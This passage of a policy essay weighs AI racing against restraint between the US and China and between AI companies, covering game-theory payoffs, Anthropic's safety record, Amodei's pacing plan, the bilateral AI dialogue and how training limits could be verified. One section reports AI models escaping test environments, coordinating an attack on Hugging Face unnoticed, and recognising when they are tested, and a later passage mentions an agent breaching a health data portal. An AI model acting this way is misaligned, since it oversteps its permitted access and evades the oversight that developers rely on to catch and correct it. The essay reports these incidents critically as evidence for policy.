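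In a longer version of the game, the countries choose a pace in each round, and AGI may arrive. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because ordinary profits from AI then matter more. If the gain from accelerating is 16, the loss is 10, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 6 more. Waiting until AGI is close is therefore a bad plan for anyone who wants restraint. Aschenbrenner similarly says that by the time both governments take the dangers seriously, both will also see how much they could lose by coming second.

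Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use made-up scores too. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the score when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A country then gains nothing by racing against a cautious rival. The scores only illustrate their opinion, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have lowered the score for racing alone further, since a country racing alone might also lose control of its AI. A score below 3 would make restraint the better choice against a cautious rival.

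They have more trouble with a rival that races whatever happens. By their scores, a country should then race too, because racing scores 1 and not racing scores 0, but they don't commit to that advice. Their table doesn't account for the possibility that human extinction is much worse than losing to a rival. Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. This answer would be much weaker if Beijing started a crash programme for superintelligence.

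### The models that left their tests

In 2026, AI models at leading American companies escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a handful of OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their developers didn't notice. Models at Anthropic and Meta also escaped and reached the internet without permission. The Associated Press also reports that AI agents interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.

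Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing how well their models could hack. The models were supposed to attack computers, but not those of other companies. Anthropic at first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning that staff had set up the tests wrongly, not that the models had bad goals. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later withdrew that explanation. A model that carries on when it finds a way out is harder to fix than a badly configured test, which a careful company can correct fairly quickly.

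These incidents show that being ahead hasn't made these companies good at containing their own models. They don't prove that racing caused the failures, since a company in no hurry can also set up a test badly. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack is particularly worrying, because a developer can't decide to stop until it knows something is wrong.

The incidents partly support the advocates' case for studying frontier systems, because researchers learned about a dangerous kind of behaviour from models that were still too weak to do great damage. But Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested. Future models may therefore pass without being safe, and companies will need more time to find out whether they are.

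### Has any company spent its lead on safety?

Anthropic has the best claim to have done so. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways it was behaving like a company in a race. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and fighting the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

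Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay development, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Calvin's list included $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. He also noted that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

Pausing the training of new models would be closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, partly in response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI research. In late September OpenAI was still citing a recent pause in training its most advanced models, but on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than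 its best public one. In its assessment that autumn, METR still found Anthropic moving faster than before. It is hard to see any large effect of the pauses on either company's lead.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development unilaterally if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that in removing this commitment the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", and that it had always paid too little attention to the harm AI does now. Anthropic has since said that it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Huamani (2026). This promise is much vaguer because the company decides for itself when the two are in tension. Outsiders may also find it harder to check. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a report that Britain's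 AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview, didn't get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

By September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His resignation post accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By his account, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trying to build superintelligence first because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

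That theory is Aschenbrenner's argument applied to companies instead of countries, and it has the same weakness. If several companies each believe they are the responsible one, each has a reason to hurry. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave much the same explanation as Coxon. He said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, but developers keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

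Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, also backed Coxon in part. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he considers today's models low risk but worries about what self-improvement might produce. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) points out that such percentages are personal guesses. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more informative, because he is in a position to know. It also makes a short pause look less useful, because six months is enough to finish checking a method that mostly works but may not be enough to invent one.

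On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the evidence included Anthropic's share filing, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The center also accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

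The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. They agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but they disagree about what it should do instead, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to go faster. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its best defence is probably the list Amodei had given Calvin a month earlier, which included support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. The list shows that Anthropic has given up money for safety, but it doesn't rebut the charge of racing, because most of the items didn't slow its research.

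Anthropic could also reply that if it stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would just take the lead. That is probably true with competitors so close behind, and it is why Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down together. But every other company in the race could use the same excuse. The reply also weakens the original case for getting ahead, because a company that can never stop without losing its lead can't use that lead to take more time on safety.

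## Can the United States compete and cooperate with China on AI?

American companies that agreed to slow down together would worry about Chinese companies catching up, so a lasting slowdown probably needs China's consent. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and warn each other of serious accidents, but neither had accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

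### American policy before the slowdown debate

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for American dominance in AI. Under the AI Action Plan, released that July, agencies would remove rules that hold AI back and could steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The government would also help sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, so that they don't buy Chinese ones. It would enforce export controls on chips more strictly, partly through features that reveal a chip's location.

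Under the plan, government testers would examine frontier models for abilities that could help hackers or makers of biological weapons, and the Pentagon's research agency would fund work on understanding and controlling AI. But the plan gives officials no power to stop a model's release, and it treats China almost entirely as a competitor whose influence in international bodies America should counter.

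Later orders mostly continued in the same direction. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, The Straits Times reports, another order let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. But that same month, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their protections against hacking. Officials had to use export-control law because Congress had passed no AI safety law. The administration will evidently intervene when it sees an immediate threat, but companies have no settled rules to plan around.

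### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep developing AI but take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers could use the extra time to study that behavior.

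His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and offered them desks, badges and laptops.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) explains that they might need government waivers, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
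3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone complies.

Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also asked for action against smuggling, unauthorised distillation and the renting of chips abroad. He called a global agreement to pause "unlikely" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). If China refused to slow down, the democracies could still do so, but only while their lead lasted.

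Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. Altman's promise was the most concrete of these responses, though it would let outsiders watch OpenAI without slowing the company.

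David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei on 13 September of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He said companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and were partly worried about lawsuits. He was right that each company could do more by itself, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, and companies that agree to slow down together may need the government's permission.

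Trump called the idea a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that he and Amodei agree on keeping China behind. Amodei is stricter on chips, since Trump has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

Beijing objected to the restrictions. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also describes an essay in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that American companies' AI could find software flaws on a large scale and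 endanger China's infrastructure. Officials in Washington say much the same about Chinese AI. Some Americans shared Beijing's complaint about Amodei's essay. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) accused him of promoting an AI Cold War while denying it.

### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session during trade talks in September.

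Xi then visited Washington for three days, ending on 25 September. The governments agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another exchange by November, and open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages on AI from both governments' statements, and none of them limits training, chips or the release of models.

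The White House calls these talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its new name for AI in general. Trump disliked the word "artificial" and said that Xi seemed to like his new term. The Chinese statement kept "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

People have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would require a warning or what the warning would contain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests one trigger, an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Australia has already reported a similar case, saying that an OpenAI agent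 had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo adds that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, and technical staff to assess the reports. California requires some reporting under SB 53, but no federal law does. Even a strict law wouldn't help if the company hadn't noticed the incident. OpenAI, for example, at first failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

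A hotline also works only if both governments are willing to answer it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI accident that looked like an attack would be harder to explain than the balloon was, and the country affected might have only hours to decide how to respond.

### What came of the November talks

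In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, though officials may have met privately.

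The main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. In its account of the meeting, China said more vaguely that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

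Trump and Xi's understanding goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments haven't defined "major operation" or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring may be close to impossible, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer chose it. The promise could still hold, since neither president has much reason to want a machine to start a war.

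The competition continued the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could otherwise rent them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

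CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had exposed a feud inside Trump's cabinet, and that Chinese officials didn't know whom to talk to. It quotes the economist Guo Shan as saying that safety talks have probably become less likely. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

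### Do Amodei's two demands fit together?

Amodei wants China to join a slowdown and also wants to restrict its access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like to Beijing if the United States controlled China's access to the computing power it needs.

The answer depends partly on how the countries slow down. If both halved the pace that Epoch AI measured, China would need 14 months instead of seven to cover America's 8-point lead. If both instead stopped at the level America had already reached, China would catch up in seven months. Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept the first arrangement, and Trump would hate the second.

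Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept permanent second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries. On this view, the restrictions are useful because America can offer to lift them. Amodei, however, wants the lead to be "as large as possible". If the restrictions stay whatever China does, they give China no reason to slow down.

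Amodei's demands are consistent as a plan for democracies to slow down without China. Restrictions would give those countries more time, and nobody would need Beijing's consent. The demands conflict at his third step, which requires China's agreement. To get it, America would probably have to offer some of its chips or some of its lead, and Amodei is reluctant to give up either.

The chips may give the United States less leverage than they seem to. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, so offering more would not win much in return. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a stronger offer, but Trump has already suggested that China might be able to buy them in two or three years without promising anything in return. Any chips sold to China would also help it break the agreement later. Renting out access to the chips would be safer, because an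 American cloud company can cut off a customer. However, the November rule moves policy in the opposite direction.

China has leverage too. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A month later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Both governments then suspended their measures, so the threats mostly cancelled each other out. An American threat to slow China's AI development could end the same way.

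So far restrictions haven't prevented talks. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks the latest ones give Beijing a reason to "negotiate night and day", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Cold War is also somewhat encouraging. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for about four decades, and Washington still signed several arms treaties with Moscow. But the first treaty limiting long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear forces, whereas Amodei's terms would require China to accept permanent inferiority.

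AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic limits and expanding them into an international agreement, partly because slowing American companies would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to copy. This could slow Chinese companies considerably if such copying, known as distillation, closes half of the gap that America's advantage in chips would otherwise create. The slowdown would still be only partial, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

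### What the two countries could agree on

Most proposals fall into four groups. The ones that would slow AI down most are also the hardest to check.

| Agreement | What each side has to check | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Very little | Some technical knowledge |
| Incident notification | Whether the other side is hiding accidents | Secrecy about its failures |
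| Limits on training | Where advanced chips are and what they are doing | Speed, and possibly America's lead |
| Global convention | The same, in every country with many advanced chips | The chance to build superintelligence first |

Joint research could start with the testing methods that Bessent mentioned. Both countries could use a test for whether a model can help design a pathogen, and neither would have to trust the other to benefit from it. But safety research can also make models more capable. For example, a better way of training an AI to follow instructions makes it safer but also more useful to an army, so governments would probably share tests more readily than training methods.

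Incident notification has a good precedent in nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report accidents whose effects might cross borders. Other countries can detect radiation for themselves, which makes silence pointless. An AI that misbehaves inside a laboratory leaves no such trace abroad, so the United States and China would each have to rely largely on the other's honesty.

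Limits on training would do much more to slow AI, and they depend on counting chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and companies typically get around 40 percent of that in training. At this rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. The larger cluster would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Analysts can identify a site of that size from its cooling equipment in satellite images, as Epoch did at Horinger, though they can't tell from the images what the chips are computing.

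Undeclared chips are the biggest gap. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A tenth of those, if gathered in one place, could exceed a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 44 days. They would need more than 14 months to exceed a limit ten times higher. Inspectors could therefore enforce a higher limit more easily, but it would also permit more dangerous AI.

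Negotiators would also have to keep lowering any numerical limit on training compute as training becomes more efficient. At the recent rate of progress, a model that initially needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train would need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> about 13 months later. A limit on training would still miss AI systems that do research after training, on chips meant for serving customers.

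Chinese officials might see chip monitoring as export controls under another name. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling hardware, which came to focus on China. Monitoring would look fairer if inspectors also counted chips in the United States.

A global convention would extend such limits to everyone. The most detailed draft, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI, would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform even 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a smaller cluster would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal. Current frontier models are far past that limit, so the convention would stop companies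 from training their next ones.

No such treaty is close. Trump rejects global regulation, and US ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Beijing wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but that does not mean it would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Drastic limits have some support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

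### The temptation to cheat

The history of biological weapons supports Aschenbrenner's objection that a treaty can't last if a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. The 1972 convention that banned these weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

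However, inspections can be imperfect as long as they catch a cheating country before it finishes. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this principle. Iran had been two or three months away from having enough material for one bomb. By limiting its centrifuges and its stock of uranium, the agreement lengthened that time to about a year, so other countries could expect to notice a breakout in time to respond.

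Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret AI project. A project that needs three months has a 73 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one that needs two years has an 8 percent chance. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore very strong against an agreement that stops both countries on the verge of superintelligence. It is much weaker against one that stops them years earlier, provided they also stop before AI can do most AI research. After that point, automated researchers could shorten a two-year project to a few months. This is a problem for Amodei, who values today's models for safety research because they are so capable.

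A country with fewer chips has less to gain from cheating on an agreement to stop AI development. If both countries had stopped at the same level and America caught China cheating after three months, American companies could restart about three months behind but with far more chips. China would have gained a small lead in a revived race that it was likely to lose. This weaker incentive to cheat is the best argument for keeping some export controls as part of an agreement. American cheating would be the greater danger for China, so a treaty that left America with most of the chips would have to give China strong inspection rights to be worth signing.

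Deals can also collapse when nobody has cheated. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Before signing an AI agreement, Chinese leaders would have to consider whether the next American president might abandon it, as well as whether their inspectors could verify American compliance.

Amodei regards his embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any slowdown, because they could see what satellites can't, such as how much research AI is doing by itself. But neither government is likely to let the other's experts into its best laboratories, where they could learn enough to copy the work. The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved a similar problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for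 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors checked what left each plant without studying the missile designs.

Inspectors at a data centre could similarly measure electricity use and the traffic between groups of chips without seeing any model weights. These measurements might distinguish one enormous training run from thousands of small jobs for customers, but engineers would have to show that a determined cheat couldn't disguise the pattern. The missile treaty took six years to negotiate, even though missiles are easy to recognise. Governments that may want an AI agreement by 2028 would need to start testing the equipment now, before they know whether they will sign one.
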